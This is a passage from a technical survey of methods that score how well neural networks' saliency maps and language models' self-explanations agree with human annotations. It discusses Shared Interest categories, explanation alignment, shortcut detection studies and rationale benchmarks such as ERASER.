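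Photographs like those of moles with coloured patches should also fall into this category, if the map is faithful. When Boggust and colleagues applied the method to a melanoma classifier, this category contained images in which the network had predicted "benign" from artifacts that occurred only in the dataset's benign images. An analyst who sees the same artifact in many maps can test whether the model relies on it by editing the photographs, as Nauta and colleagues did. The annotation may also be at fault. One of the creators of SIS found beer reviews in this category whose annotations were incomplete or wrong.

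Distractors have the same low overlap, but the prediction is wrong. In one photograph labeled "moped", the network predicts "church", and S covers a church in the background. The prediction is reasonable, but it counts as an error because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label. In other cases the background misleads the network, as when it predicts "arctic fox" from snow. A beer review describes the smell as "sweet malty lagery", but the network predicts a negative rating from "metal", "corn" and "nothing awesome" elsewhere in the text. Boggust and colleagues suggest that the network may be responding to the reviewer's overall opinion rather than to the aroma.

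The map of a distractor explains the class the network predicted rather than the labelled one. If the network answers "church" for a photograph labelled "moped", the map shows why it chose "church", but not whether it also recognised the moped. A second map, computed for "moped", would help to show that. Networks trained with one label per photograph can still learn about other objects in the scene. When Boggust and colleagues brushed over a person's hat in a photograph labelled "otterhound", the classes whose maps best matched the region were "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet".

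### Context dependent and context confusion

In a correctly labelled photograph of a streetcar, S includes both the streetcar and the train tracks. GTC is high because S covers the object, and SC is low because much of S lies outside the box. In a beer review, the network uses the annotated words "rich" and "smells" along with "nutty", "cocoa" and "almond" from outside the annotation. The analyst should check whether the prediction needs the context, for example by masking the tracks and the streetcar separately. This check doesn't settle whether a model should use such context.

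LIME's fixed cutoff can also put a photograph in this category. If the streetcar occupies only three super-pixels, S may include two background super-pixels with very small weights, so it is worth comparing the weights before concluding that the tracks mattered.

In one example of context confusion, a trailer truck stands next to a field, the salient region S includes the field, and the network predicts "harvester". If masking the field changed the prediction to "trailer truck", the analyst would have good evidence that the field caused the error. If the network still predicted "harvester", the analyst would need to look more closely at the truck. Context confusion also occurs in a beer review, where the network uses the aroma sentence and the text around it, which contains words such as "impressive" and "extremely". It predicts 0.9, but the reviewer gave 0.6.

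### Where the categories came from

Boggust and colleagues developed the eight categories through repeated rounds of qualitative analysis rather than deriving them from the formulas. They computed the scores for a dataset, sorted the examples, looked at them individually and noted recurring patterns. They then applied the scores to more datasets and models, checked that the patterns appeared again, and refined the definitions. Their analysis included image and text data, classification and rating prediction, convolutional and recurrent networks, and saliency methods with and without gradients.

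This is good evidence that the patterns occur in many settings. But the paper gives examples without counts, so it doesn't show how common each category is or how many predictions fit none of them. It also doesn't report whether different analysts would sort the same examples the same way. In one case study, Boggust and colleagues describe wrong predictions in an "insufficient context" category, whose name is not among the eight and could mean either insufficient subset or distractor.

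### Overlapping definitions and gaps between them

The written definitions of the categories overlap. When S lies wholly inside the annotation, SC is 1 and IoU equals GTC. A correct prediction based only on a small part of the tractor therefore has a low GTC, which makes it a sufficient subset, and an equally low IoU, which makes it sufficient context. Similarly, when S contains the whole annotation and much else, IoU equals SC, and a context-dependent prediction also qualifies as sufficient context. The overlap matters because the category names describe different problems, such as relying on part of the object (a tractor's tyre) or on something that isn't part of it (a helmet, when the object is a snowmobile).

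Human-aligned predictions don't have this problem, because a high IoU guarantees that GTC and SC are high too.

The four saliency sets from the 10 by 10 grid show how much the categories depend on the cut-offs for "high" and "low". Suppose the classifier's prediction is correct in each case. One analyst uses a single cut-off and calls scores of 0.5 or more high and all others low. Another calls scores of 0.3 or less low and scores of 0.7 or more high, and treats those in between as neither.

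| Saliency set | IoU / GTC / SC | Single cut-off at 0.5 | Low up to 0.3, high from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | 0.82 / 0.90 / 0.90 | Human aligned | Human aligned |
| Small part of the mole | 0.20 / 0.20 / 1.00 | Sufficient subset and sufficient context | Sufficient subset and sufficient context |
| Nearly the whole image | 0.44 / 1.00 / 0.44 | Context dependent and sufficient context | None |
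| Coloured patch only | 0 / 0 / 0 | Sufficient context | Sufficient context |

For incorrect predictions, the corresponding names in the right-hand column of the first table apply, with the same overlaps and gaps.

A single cut-off gives every prediction at least one category, but some of the results are odd. If S covers 60% of the mole and 60% of S lies on the mole, the IoU is only 0.43. The prediction would count as sufficient context even though most of S is on the mole. Two cut-offs avoid this by leaving the prediction unclassified, but they also exclude some good matches. With both GTC and SC at 0.80, the IoU is 0.67, just too low for human aligned.

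An analyst can remove the overlap by requiring both GTC and SC to be low for the sufficient context and distractor categories. This rule fits most of the examples, and in one case study Boggust and colleagues describe the sufficient-context reviews as those where S and the annotation are disjoint. The gaps remain, but predictions with middling scores are probably better left unclassified, since an analyst can still rank them by score.

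Zhao and colleagues use a simpler scheme, based partly on the Shared Interest categories. They use separate intervals of GTC and SC to sort Grad-CAM maps into those that overestimate the object, underestimate it or partially align with it. They don't consider whether the prediction is correct, because they are studying how people perceive the maps. Their participants were more willing to accept a map that overestimated an object than one that underestimated it. Someone sorting maps by eye might therefore overlook context-dependent predictions more easily than subsets.

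### How the size of the saliency set affects the category

GTC and SC have the same numerator, |S ∩ G|, so whenever the sets overlap,

GTC / SC = |S| / |G|

If the analyst uses the same cut-offs for both scores, SC can be high while GTC is low only when S is smaller than the annotation, and GTC can be high while SC is low only when S is larger. The relative sizes of the two sets therefore determine whether a partial match can be a subset or a context category. If a rule fixes the size of S, large objects will tend to produce subsets and small ones context-dependent predictions, even if the network treats them the same way.

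The effect is more drastic under the rule that S must have as many features as the annotation. GTC and SC are then equal, so one can't be high while the other is low. Both subset categories, along with context dependent and context confusion, must therefore be empty. Finding no context-dependent predictions under this rule tells an analyst nothing about the model.

Even a cutoff based on saliency values can move a prediction from one category to another. Take the earlier map that ranks eight cells of the coloured patch just ahead of the 40 cells of the mole, and suppose that the classifier correctly predicts "benign":

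- A strict threshold keeps only the patch, which makes the prediction sufficient context.
- A looser threshold also keeps the whole mole, which raises IoU to 0.83 and makes the prediction human aligned.
- A very loose threshold keeps 90 cells. GTC is 1.00, but SC and IoU fall to 0.44. With a single cut-off at 0.5, the prediction is context dependent, and it also meets the definition of sufficient context.

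The model, photograph and map are the same throughout. An analyst who saw only the first result would suspect that the classifier relies on an artifact, but would have little reason to look further after seeing only the second.

Boggust and colleagues present an example of each of the eight categories for six saliency methods, including Vanilla Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, using photographs of vehicles. Each map keeps the pixels more than one standard deviation above its mean. The categories are therefore not specific to LIME, but the examples don't show whether a given photograph stays in the same category when the method changes, which an analyst would need to know before acting on a single case. As a simple precaution, an analyst can sort the dataset under several thresholds and give more weight to predictions whose category doesn't change.

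### What "correct" and "sufficient" mean

Whether a prediction counts as correct depends on the labels, which can be wrong. If ImageNet accepted both "moped" and "motor scooter" for the ambiguous photograph, the prediction would move from confuser to human aligned without any change in the network or the map. Changing the label can also change the overlap, because the annotation marks the object that the label names. If the photograph of the moped and the church had the label "church" and a box around the church, the prediction could move from distractor to human aligned.

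Rating predictions also have a sharp cutoff between correct and incorrect. If a reviewer rated an aroma 0.6, a prediction of 0.64 counts as correct and one of 0.66 as incorrect. With the same high overlap, the first would be human aligned and the second a confuser, though the two predictions differ by a tenth of a star.

A subset is sufficient only if the network makes the same prediction from that subset alone, and overlap scores can't show this. LIME doesn't check it either, so the five super-pixels with the largest weights may not be enough on their own. To test whether the tyre is sufficient, an analyst would have to grey out everything else and see whether the network still predicts "tractor".

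Boggust and colleagues made the claim more directly in the 2021 workshop version. They wrote that when IoU is low and the prediction is correct, the features outside the annotation contain "sufficient information" for the prediction. In the 2022 paper, they wrote that those features contain information "correlated with" it. They also changed their description of the field beside the truck, which "caused" the prediction of "harvester" in the 2021 version and was "important" to it in the 2022 one. The later wording fits the evidence better, but they kept the same category names.

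The category names are more accurate for the beer reviews, because SIS and the stopping rule for Integrated Gradients both check that the selected words are enough on their own to support the prediction. But SIS can return more than one set, as it did with the patch and the mole in the earlier example. Using the patch as S would put the prediction in the sufficient context category, and using the mole would put it in the human aligned category. An analyst who saw only one of these results would not learn that the network could use either region, so it is better to score all the sets that SIS finds.

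When SIS explains a wrong prediction, the words in S are "insufficient" only in the sense that the network did not reach the right answer from them. They are still enough to make it produce the wrong one. The label also suggests that more of the annotated evidence would have corrected the error, which the scores don't test. In the review with the "vague" odour, the network's input included the words about malt and hops, and it still predicted 0.3.

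### Cut-offs that depend on the model

Boggust and colleagues advise analysts to base "high" and "low" on each distribution of scores, but they give no numerical cut-offs in the paper or in the README of their public code. Anyone applying the categories to another dataset has to choose cut-offs and should report them, because different cut-offs can place the same scores in different categories.

The variation in scores across networks and saliency methods is a good reason not to fix one value for all models. Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023), in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, used the three scores without the eight categories. They compared saliency maps from four image networks with human attention masks for 100 ImageNet photographs, using Grad-CAM and XRAI, which scores whole regions. The average IoU ranged from 0.08 to 0.26 across combinations of network and method. For the Swin Transformer,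 it was 0.079 with XRAI and 0.264 with Grad-CAM.

With a cut-off of 0.5, few photographs would fall in the high-IoU categories at the bottom of this range. When the average is 0.079, at most 15 of the 100 photographs can have an IoU of 0.5 or more, because 16 would raise the average to at least 0.08. If "high" instead means the top quarter of each distribution, 25 photographs qualify for every combination, apart from ties. But the cut-off for the Swin Transformer with XRAI could then be no higher than 0.32, so a photograph could count as human aligned even if S and the attention mask shared less than a third of their combined area.

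Relative cut-offs help find the photographs where one model agrees most and least with people, but they are unsuitable for comparing models by the size of their categories, because the cut-off largely determines that size in advance. Even a classifier that relied mostly on patches and ruler markings would have a top quarter for agreement, and every correct prediction in it would count as human aligned.

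## Scoring a whole model by its agreement with annotations

Sorting predictions into categories helps an analyst decide which photographs to look at, but it doesn't give a number for comparing one model with another. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Explanation Alignment*, propose one. They compute an overlap score for every input in a dataset and take the average:

Explanation alignment = (1/N) × Σ Aᵢ

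Here N is the number of inputs and Aᵢ is the score for input i, which can be its IoU or its Pointing Game result (0 or 1). Bang and colleagues report this average alongside accuracy, as a measure of how often a model decides for the right reasons. Unlike the eight categories, the average doesn't account for whether each prediction was correct.

In the Pointing Game, the average is the share of inputs whose most salient feature lies inside the annotation. An average IoU is harder to interpret, because a value of 0.3 could come from moderate overlap on every image or from a perfect match on three images in ten and no overlap on the rest.

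Either average can also hide where the misses occur. Suppose a lesion classifier used the coloured patch in images that have one and the mole in all others. About 41% of the ISIC images that Nauta and colleagues retrieved contain a patch, so its Pointing Game average would be about 59%. Because only benign images contain patches, it would score 100% on malignant images and 54% on benign ones. A classifier whose misses were spread evenly over both classes could have the same average, so the analyst should also compute the score for each class.

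Bang and colleagues argue that averaging makes up for one-off mistakes by the saliency method. This is true of random mistakes, but a method that errs in the same direction on every image will shift the average.

### A coloured square beside the digit

The simplest experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black. Bang and colleagues added a 5 by 5 coloured square to the top-left corner of every image. In one version, each digit had its own colour, so every 0 had a red square and every 1 an orange one. In the other, the colours were random. They trained a small convolutional network on each version and computed Vanilla Gradients maps.

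| Training data | Accuracy, matching colours | Accuracy, random colours | Top pixel on the digit | Top pixel in the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% | 0.0% |
| Matching colours | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% | 93.7% |

On test images with matching colours, the network that had learned the shortcut looks slightly better than the other network, but its alignment with the digit is far lower, at 4.8% against 69.9% by the Pointing Game and 0.087 against 0.294 by IoU. An analyst could notice this difference without suspecting that the network relied on the square.

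Once the analyst suspects the square, they can use it as the annotation. Bang and colleagues did this on the images with random colours, and the last column of the table shows the results. The square fills 25 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels, about 3%, so 93.7% is far above chance.

However, the location of the most salient pixel overstates how much the network relied on colour. If the random colours were evenly distributed, the square's colour would match the right digit one time in ten. A network that used only the colour whenever its most salient pixel lay in the square could then be right on at most 16% of these images (a tenth of the 93.7%, plus the other 6.3%). The network was right on 46.1%, so the digit must have influenced many answers for which the most salient pixel was in the square.

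The other network's score of 69.9% is also hard to interpret by itself. Its top pixel was never in the square, so when it missed the digit it was presumably on the black background. That can be reasonable, because Vanilla Gradients measures sensitivity, and brightening the gap on the left of a 3 could turn it into an 8. But an annotation of only the white strokes leaves that gap out.

### Hair colour and smiles

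In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, smiles are more common among black-haired people than among blond ones. Bang and colleagues exaggerated this correlation for their next experiment. In their biased training set, faces that fit the pattern outnumbered those that didn't by 100 to 1, and in the biased test set by 10 to 1. They trained one ResNet-50 to detect smiles on the biased data and another on balanced data, where hair colour did not predict smiling.

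On the biased test set, the hair-biased network scored 93.6% and the unbiased one 91.8%. On balanced test data, the biased network fell to 66.2%, while the unbiased one scored 92.4%. The biased network correctly classified more than 99% of faces in each of the two common groups, but only 15% and 47% in the two rare ones.

A developer would run that second test only after suspecting hair colour. To compute explanation alignment, Bang and colleagues needed only an annotation of the mouth, which they derived from the positions of its corners. In Grad-CAM maps for the biased test set, the biased network's top feature lay on the mouth in 0% of images and its average IoU was 0.005, compared with 26.3% and 0.175 for the unbiased network. In sample maps, the biased network often highlighted hair or eyebrows.

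The unbiased network's saliency maps still missed the mouth on 73.7% of faces. Its sample maps included cheeks and eyes, which Bang and colleagues consider equally good evidence of a smile. They suggest annotating the entire face in a future analysis. Without the biased network for comparison, an analyst might have taken the unbiased network's 26.3% agreement with the mouth annotations as a sign of a shortcut.

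### Equally accurate models that score differently

Bang and colleagues then trained three more networks on the balanced data, using the same procedure each time. They compared the Grad-CAM maps with masks for five parts of the face. The percentage for each part is how often it contained the top feature.

| Network | Accuracy | Mouth | Nose | Eyes | Hair | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
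| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 2.4% | 0.2% | over 99.9% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 99.9% |

If the analyst had annotated only the mouth, network B would have scored 0.2%, almost the same as the hair-biased network's 0%. That would have been a false alarm, because B learned from data in which hair colour was useless, and its top feature was almost never in the hair. With the skin annotation, which includes the other facial regions, all three networks pass easily. Bang and colleagues don't report the hair-biased network's score against the skin, so it isn't clear whether this broader annotation would still have exposed its bias.

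The mouth scores of these three networks span 84 points, while the two networks in the hair experiment differ by 26. The comparison is rough because the mouth regions were drawn differently, but it suggests that chance differences between training runs can move the score more than a severe bias does. An analyst who compares one biased and one unbiased network can't tell the effect of bias from the effect of chance. It would help to train several networks of each kind and to annotate the suspected region as well as the expected one.

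Grad-CAM's low resolution may make the networks seem more different than they are. The last feature map of a ResNet-50 has one cell for each 32-by-32-pixel block of the input, so a shift of one cell could move the peak from the mouth to the nose.

Bang and colleagues suggest using such differences to choose a model. For example, if people are likely to wear masks, a developer might prefer a network that relies on features other than the mouth. But of these three networks, B relies most on the nose, which a mask usually also covers.

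### What moves the score across 195 networks

To see what else affects explanation alignment, Bang and colleagues computed it for 195 published ImageNet classifiers, using ImageNet's bounding boxes as the annotations. The networks had between 1 and 200 million parameters, and their accuracies spanned more than 25 percentage points. The team made Vanilla Gradients maps for all 195 networks and Grad-CAM maps for the 150 with convolutional layers.

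The saliency method had a large effect on the scores. Average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with Vanilla Gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so a score of 0.15 would be high for Vanilla Gradients but low for Grad-CAM. The thresholds probably contribute to this gap, since a threshold that keeps few pixels limits the IoU with a large box.

Transformers, which process an image as a set of square patches, scored lower than convolutional networks. Bang and colleagues attribute this partly to the saliency maps, because Vanilla Gradients often marks rectangular blocks in a transformer's input but a more continuous pattern in a convolutional network's. They conclude that scores from the two kinds of network aren't directly comparable. A transformer's lower score is therefore poor evidence that it relies more on the background.

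The choice between IoU and the Pointing Game made less difference. The two rankings of the networks had a Spearman correlation of 0.902, where 1 would mean the same order, and Bang and colleagues call the scores interchangeable for relative comparisons. But the networks vary so much in architecture that some of this correlation may come from differences between families. The two scores can also rank closely matched networks differently. CaiT, a transformer, and ResNeSt, a convolutional network, both have an accuracy of 85%, but ResNeSt has the higher average IoU (0.07 against 0.05) and CaiT has the higher Pointing Game score (51% against 45%).

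Accurate networks often had low alignment, and some less accurate ones had high alignment. A small MobileNet with only 63% accuracy had an average IoU of 0.13 and a Pointing Game score of 78%, well above CaiT and ResNeSt. Bang and colleagues think the MobileNet benefited from ImageNet's large boxes, since its maps were less focused. They also point out that a model can rely on a misleading feature of the object itself, such as the red of an apple.

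Large boxes also raise the hit rate expected by chance, which the study doesn't report. CaiT's top pixel was inside the box on 51% of photographs, but always choosing the centre pixel might do at least as well.

Alignment varied even among convolutional networks of nearly equal accuracy. ConvNeXt Tiny and two networks from the RegNet family all had accuracies of 81 or 82%, and their average IoUs were 0.35, 0.47 and 0.57. If all three scores come from the same saliency method, the networks differ in a way that accuracy doesn't measure. The scores don't show which network would perform best on new photographs.

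### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Bang and colleagues claim that explanation alignment can identify biases without prior knowledge that they exist. Two years earlier, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about explanations in general.

They planted shortcuts in three datasets: X-rays of hands, labelled by stage of bone development; X-rays of knees, labelled by severity of arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it always marked a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked the pre-puberty class.

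To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as a shortcut model if it reassigned more than 85% of these images to the marked class, and as a clean model if it reassigned fewer than 10% for any of the shortcuts. They then computed maps with Vanilla Gradients, Integrated Gradients and two related methods, and compared the maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. As a rule of thumb, they treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

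The results below are for Vanilla Gradients on the hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | A high value means | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map and an ideal map of the shortcut, on images with the shortcut | The map reveals the shortcut | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Shortcut model's map and clean model's map, on images without the shortcut | The map gives no warning | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Shortcut model's map and clean model's map, on images with the shortcut | The map may raise a false alarm | 0.51 | 0.48 |

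The maps revealed the tag when it was in the image, but not the blur. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that maps of images without the shortcut could not reliably alert anyone to it. The two models' maps did differ, since a similarity of 0.37 is weak by the researchers' own rule. But someone checking a single model has no clean model to compare it with, and a map that differs from a clean model's need not look suspicious.

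They also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (would definitely not recommend for use) to 5 (definitely would). Participants who had not been told about possible shortcuts gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3 when they saw saliency maps, and 4 when they saw only its predictions. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, the median with saliency maps was still 3. The only explanation method that lowered the median to 2 was TCAV, which tests a model's sensitivity to a concept that the user names, and it did so only among participants who had been warned.

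These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Bang and colleagues and Adebayo and colleagues mean different things by an unknown shortcut. In Bang and colleagues' experiments on digits and smiles, every test image contains a coloured square or a person's hair, and the imagined analyst hasn't thought of it. In the main test by Adebayo and colleagues, the analyst also lacks images that contain the shortcut. When the images did contain the hospital tag, their maps marked it too. An analyst with outlines of the bones could then have measured how much saliency fell outside them without thinking of hospital tags.

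A dataset's average agreement score can reveal an unsuspected shortcut if the shortcut is visible, lies outside the annotation and appears in enough of the test images. If a tag appears in only 2% of them, a model that relies on it can lose at most 2 percentage points on its Pointing Game average.

Bang and colleagues write that models with high alignment consistently rely on the features that matter to people. This conflicts with evidence that saliency maps can fail to mark a shortcut. When the shortcut was the blurred background, the maps' similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.35 across all datasets and methods. If a classifier relies on the blur but its map marks the dog, its alignment will be high. Bang and colleagues did not test this kind of shortcut.

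The results on false alarms also conflict. On MNIST, the clean network's top pixel was never in the coloured square, but Adebayo and colleagues report that clean models' maps also seemed to mark the tag. In the dog photographs, the clean models' Vanilla Gradients maps were more similar to an ideal map of the tag (0.76) than the shortcut models' maps were (0.71). Either the maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it, or the similarity measure was a poor test.

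Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) give reasons to doubt the measure in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They built artificial heatmaps for a simple task, telling hearts from ovals, in which the shortcut was a stripe. Heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, and perfect heatmaps scored 1.000. They propose a different test, in which a second classifier predicts from a heatmap whether it came from a model that relies on the shortcut.

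For each shortcut, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones, used maps from 70 of each to train the second classifier, and tested it on maps from the remaining 30 of each. Guessing would be right half the time. On simple images of shapes with a square as the shortcut, the classifier was right 80% of the time overall. Even when the square was absent, it was right 84% of the time if the image belonged to the class the square had marked, but only 59% of the time if the image belonged to another class.

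The maps therefore contained information about a shortcut that wasn't in the image, although Cardozo and colleagues say people often can't see it. This weakens the conclusion that saliency maps are uninformative in such cases, but it doesn't give an analyst a practical way to find an unknown shortcut. The second classifier learned from models already labelled as shortcut or clean, and the analyst doesn't have those labels. An overlap score can be computed without them, but it would detect the shortcut only if the maps differed in how much of their saliency lay inside the annotation.

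### Whether agreement predicts performance on new data

A model that uses the same evidence as people may cope better when the data change. Bang and colleagues tested a version of this idea with their ImageNet networks. For each network, they trained a simple classifier on its internal representations of images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, using one example per class. Explanation alignment on ImageNet did not correlate with accuracy on this task.

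This is weak evidence against the idea. As Bang and colleagues note, CIFAR-100 pictures usually contain a single object, so a network may not need to ignore much background. The task also requires learning new classes, whereas a shortcut causes errors when familiar objects appear without the feature that used to accompany them. Since scores aren't comparable between architectures, a relationship within one family of networks could also disappear when families are pooled.

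In the experiments on digits and smiles, models with low alignment became much less accurate once the shortcut stopped working. But Bang and colleagues had built both the shortcut and the test in which it failed, and they do not report a comparable test of ordinary ImageNet networks.

In a much larger study, *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 ImageNet networks on nine qualities. They used a different measure of object focus, replacing the background of each photograph with one from another class and recording how far accuracy fell. They measured robustness as accuracy on altered images, such as sketches and silhouettes, relative to accuracy on ordinary photographs. Object focus correlated strongly with this robustness and with almost every other quality they measured.

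The correlation supports the idea that relying on the object helps a network generalise, but doesn't show that object focus is the cause. Larger training datasets tended to improve most of the qualities together. Robustness can also improve without a change in object focus. In 24 comparisons between standard networks and vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, average robustness rose from 0.56 to 1.00 while object focus stayed at 0.93.

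The correlation also may not hold for saliency scores. Hesse and colleagues left explanations out of their comparison because the results would depend on explanation methods that might vary between networks. In their comparison, transformers had slightly better object focus than comparable convolutional networks (0.93 against 0.92), but Bang and colleagues found that transformers had lower explanation alignment. The two studies used different networks and tests, but their results are consistent with the view that transformers scored lower on alignment because their maps were patch-shaped, not because they relied more on the background.

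Maps can also make a network look better than it is. Earlier research had found that transformers trained without labels produce attention maps that closely follow the outlines of objects. Hesse and colleagues added only a final classification layer to networks trained without labels and measured an average object focus of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for ordinary supervised networks. They suggest that attention maps may not be reliable explanations. Ranking these networks by how well their attention maps match the objects could therefore give the wrong order.

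Agreement with people may also be falling in newer networks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares the saliency maps of more than 100 networks with maps of human attention. The score is the rank correlation between the two maps, divided by the average agreement between people, so that a network isn't penalised where people also disagree with each other. The paper reports that scores have dropped in recent models, and argues that developers should consider this agreement to reduce reliance on spurious correlations. The drop alone doesn't show that these models generalise worse.

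Another approach is to change where a model's saliency falls during training and see whether its performance improves. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) describes ALIGN, which trains a classifier so that its saliency matches a mask of the regions relevant to the task. On VLCS, a benchmark that combines four photograph collections, ALIGN usually outperformed other methods on collections it had not been trained on. After training on one collection, LabelMe, it reached 96.63% on another, Caltech101, compared with 91.92% for the best competing method. But a component of the system learned the masks, so they were not human annotations. The result supports guiding saliency during training, but it does not show whether a model's agreement with human annotations predicts how well it will generalise.

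Training can also change the maps without improving accuracy. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, first trained one transformer to caption bird photographs and another to name the species, then trained both to name the species. The caption-trained network put 61% of its saliency on the background, compared with 69% for the other, and relatively more on annotated parts such as the beak and wings. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 84.7% against 85.7%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

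Masking the most salient regions reduced the caption-trained network's confidence more sharply, so its maps probably identified regions that mattered to it. Kibria and Lafond say it is still unknown whether the network is robust to a change in the data. Testing both networks on the same species against unfamiliar backgrounds would be a direct way to find out whether the lower share of background saliency has any practical benefit.

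## Comparing language and vision-language models with human evidence

The networks compared so far returned a class or a rating, and the analyst had to work out from a saliency map which parts of the input they had used. A language model answers in words, so a user can also ask it which parts mattered. Researchers have compared both kinds of explanation with human evidence, and the two kinds don't always match.

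### Scoring words instead of pixels

For text, the features are words or tokens, which are the words and pieces of words into which a language model splits its input. Suppose a reader labels the sentence below as positive and marks its last three words as the rationale, and a saliency method scores each word.

| | The | plot | drags | but | the | acting | is | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
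| Saliency score | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| In the rationale | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

If the analyst keeps the two highest scores, S contains "superb" and "drags". One of these two words is in the rationale, so precision (SC) is 0.50, and S contains one of the three marked words, so recall (GTC) is 0.33. Token-level F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

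F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2|S ∩ G| / (|S| + |G|)

Here F1 is 0.40 and the IoU is 0.25. For a single text, F1 always equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so both scores rank texts in the same order, but F1 is higher.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) needs no cutoff. The analyst goes down the ranking and notes the precision each time a marked word appears. "Superb" comes first (precision 1/1), "acting" third (2/3) and "is" sixth (3/6). Each adds a third to recall, so the area is the average of the three precisions, 0.72.

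Both scores became standard through *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark assembled from seven existing datasets with human rationales, including movie reviews, fact checking and questions about medical trials. *ERASER* also proposed a stricter score that counts a predicted passage as a match only if its IoU with a marked passage exceeds 0.5. Under this score, "superb" alone would not match "acting is superb". The rationales don't always include all the evidence in a text, so DeYoung, Jain and colleagues collected exhaustive ones for part of the test data. Without exhaustive rationales, a model can lose precision for choosing good evidence that nobody marked.

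In *BAGEL*, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) adopted F1 and AUPRC for graph neural networks, which take networks of linked items as input. They object to calling such scores "accuracy" because the scores measure only plausibility.

As with images, these scores should be compared with chance. If S contains as many words as the rationale, choosing words at random gives an expected F1 of |G|/N, the share of words that people marked. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) examined datasets in which this share ranged from 1% to 46%. AUPRC should also be compared with chance. On ERASER's commonsense questions, random saliency scores reached an AUPRC of 0.594, higher than LIME (0.544) or gradients (0.585).

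In ERASER, the scores that agreed best with human annotations were also not the most faithful to the model. On movie reviews, attention weights, which set how much a network draws on each token, had the highest agreement, with an AUPRC of 0.417. LIME scored 0.280, barely above the random baseline of 0.259, but removing LIME's top words lowered the network's confidence more than removing the top words by attention.

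Some ERASER models avoid this problem by first selecting words and then predicting from those words alone. Two such models were almost equally good at judging whether one sentence follows from another (0.917 and 0.903), but their token-level F1 scores against human rationales were 0.69 and 0.38. The first model had also been trained on the human rationales.

### Asking the model which words mattered

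A saliency method examines the run that produced the model's answer, such as the token "positive". A self-explanation is text the model generates in response to a separate request. Models learn from human writing which words people cite for a label, so a model can list those words even if they didn't influence its answer. For example, a model might identify a report of forced labour by the news agency's name, but still cite "violence" and "threats" when asked for evidence. High agreement with human annotations would then show that the model has learned which words people count as evidence, even though it didn't use them to reach its answer.

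*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) studies both kinds of explanation. The revised version tests four open models from 2024 and 2025: Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. For movie reviews and news articles about forced labour, Brandl and Eberle asked each model for a label and, if the label was correct, for the words or passages that supported it. For claims about climate change, the models marked the evidence before judging the claim.

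Brandl and Eberle measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example sentence, S and the rationale both include "superb" and both leave out four other words, so they agree on five of the eight words, an observed agreement of 0.625. Two random sets of the same sizes would agree on 0.5625 of the words on average, so kappa is only 0.14, although F1 is 0.40.

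| Task | Average length in tokens | Kappa between self-explanations and human rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of movie reviews | 21 | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Forced labour: abusive conditions | 945 | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
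| Claims about climate change | 200 | 0.12 to 0.24 |

Each range covers the four models, and the length given for forced labour is the average for the whole set of articles. For sentiment, kappa fell to 0.31–0.33 for Mistral in Danish and Italian and for Gemma3 in Danish.

Agreement was higher where the evidence consisted of obvious keywords, such as "hours" for overtime. The low scores on climate claims partly reflect disagreement among the human annotators, whose average pairwise kappa was only 0.36. Gemma3 had the highest agreement overall but was the weakest of the four at detecting forced labour, so naming plausible evidence and making the right decision seem to be partly separate skills.

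Having a language model judge the rationales would be cheaper than recruiting experts, but the evidence that a model can replace them is weak. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) asked Gemma, Llama and Mixtral models whether extracted passages were enough to explain the outcomes of human-rights cases. The models' agreement with a legal expert was at best fair (kappa between 0.2 and 0.4). With only 30 documents, the confidence intervals were too wide for even that figure to be reliable.

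### Attributions that highlight the formatting

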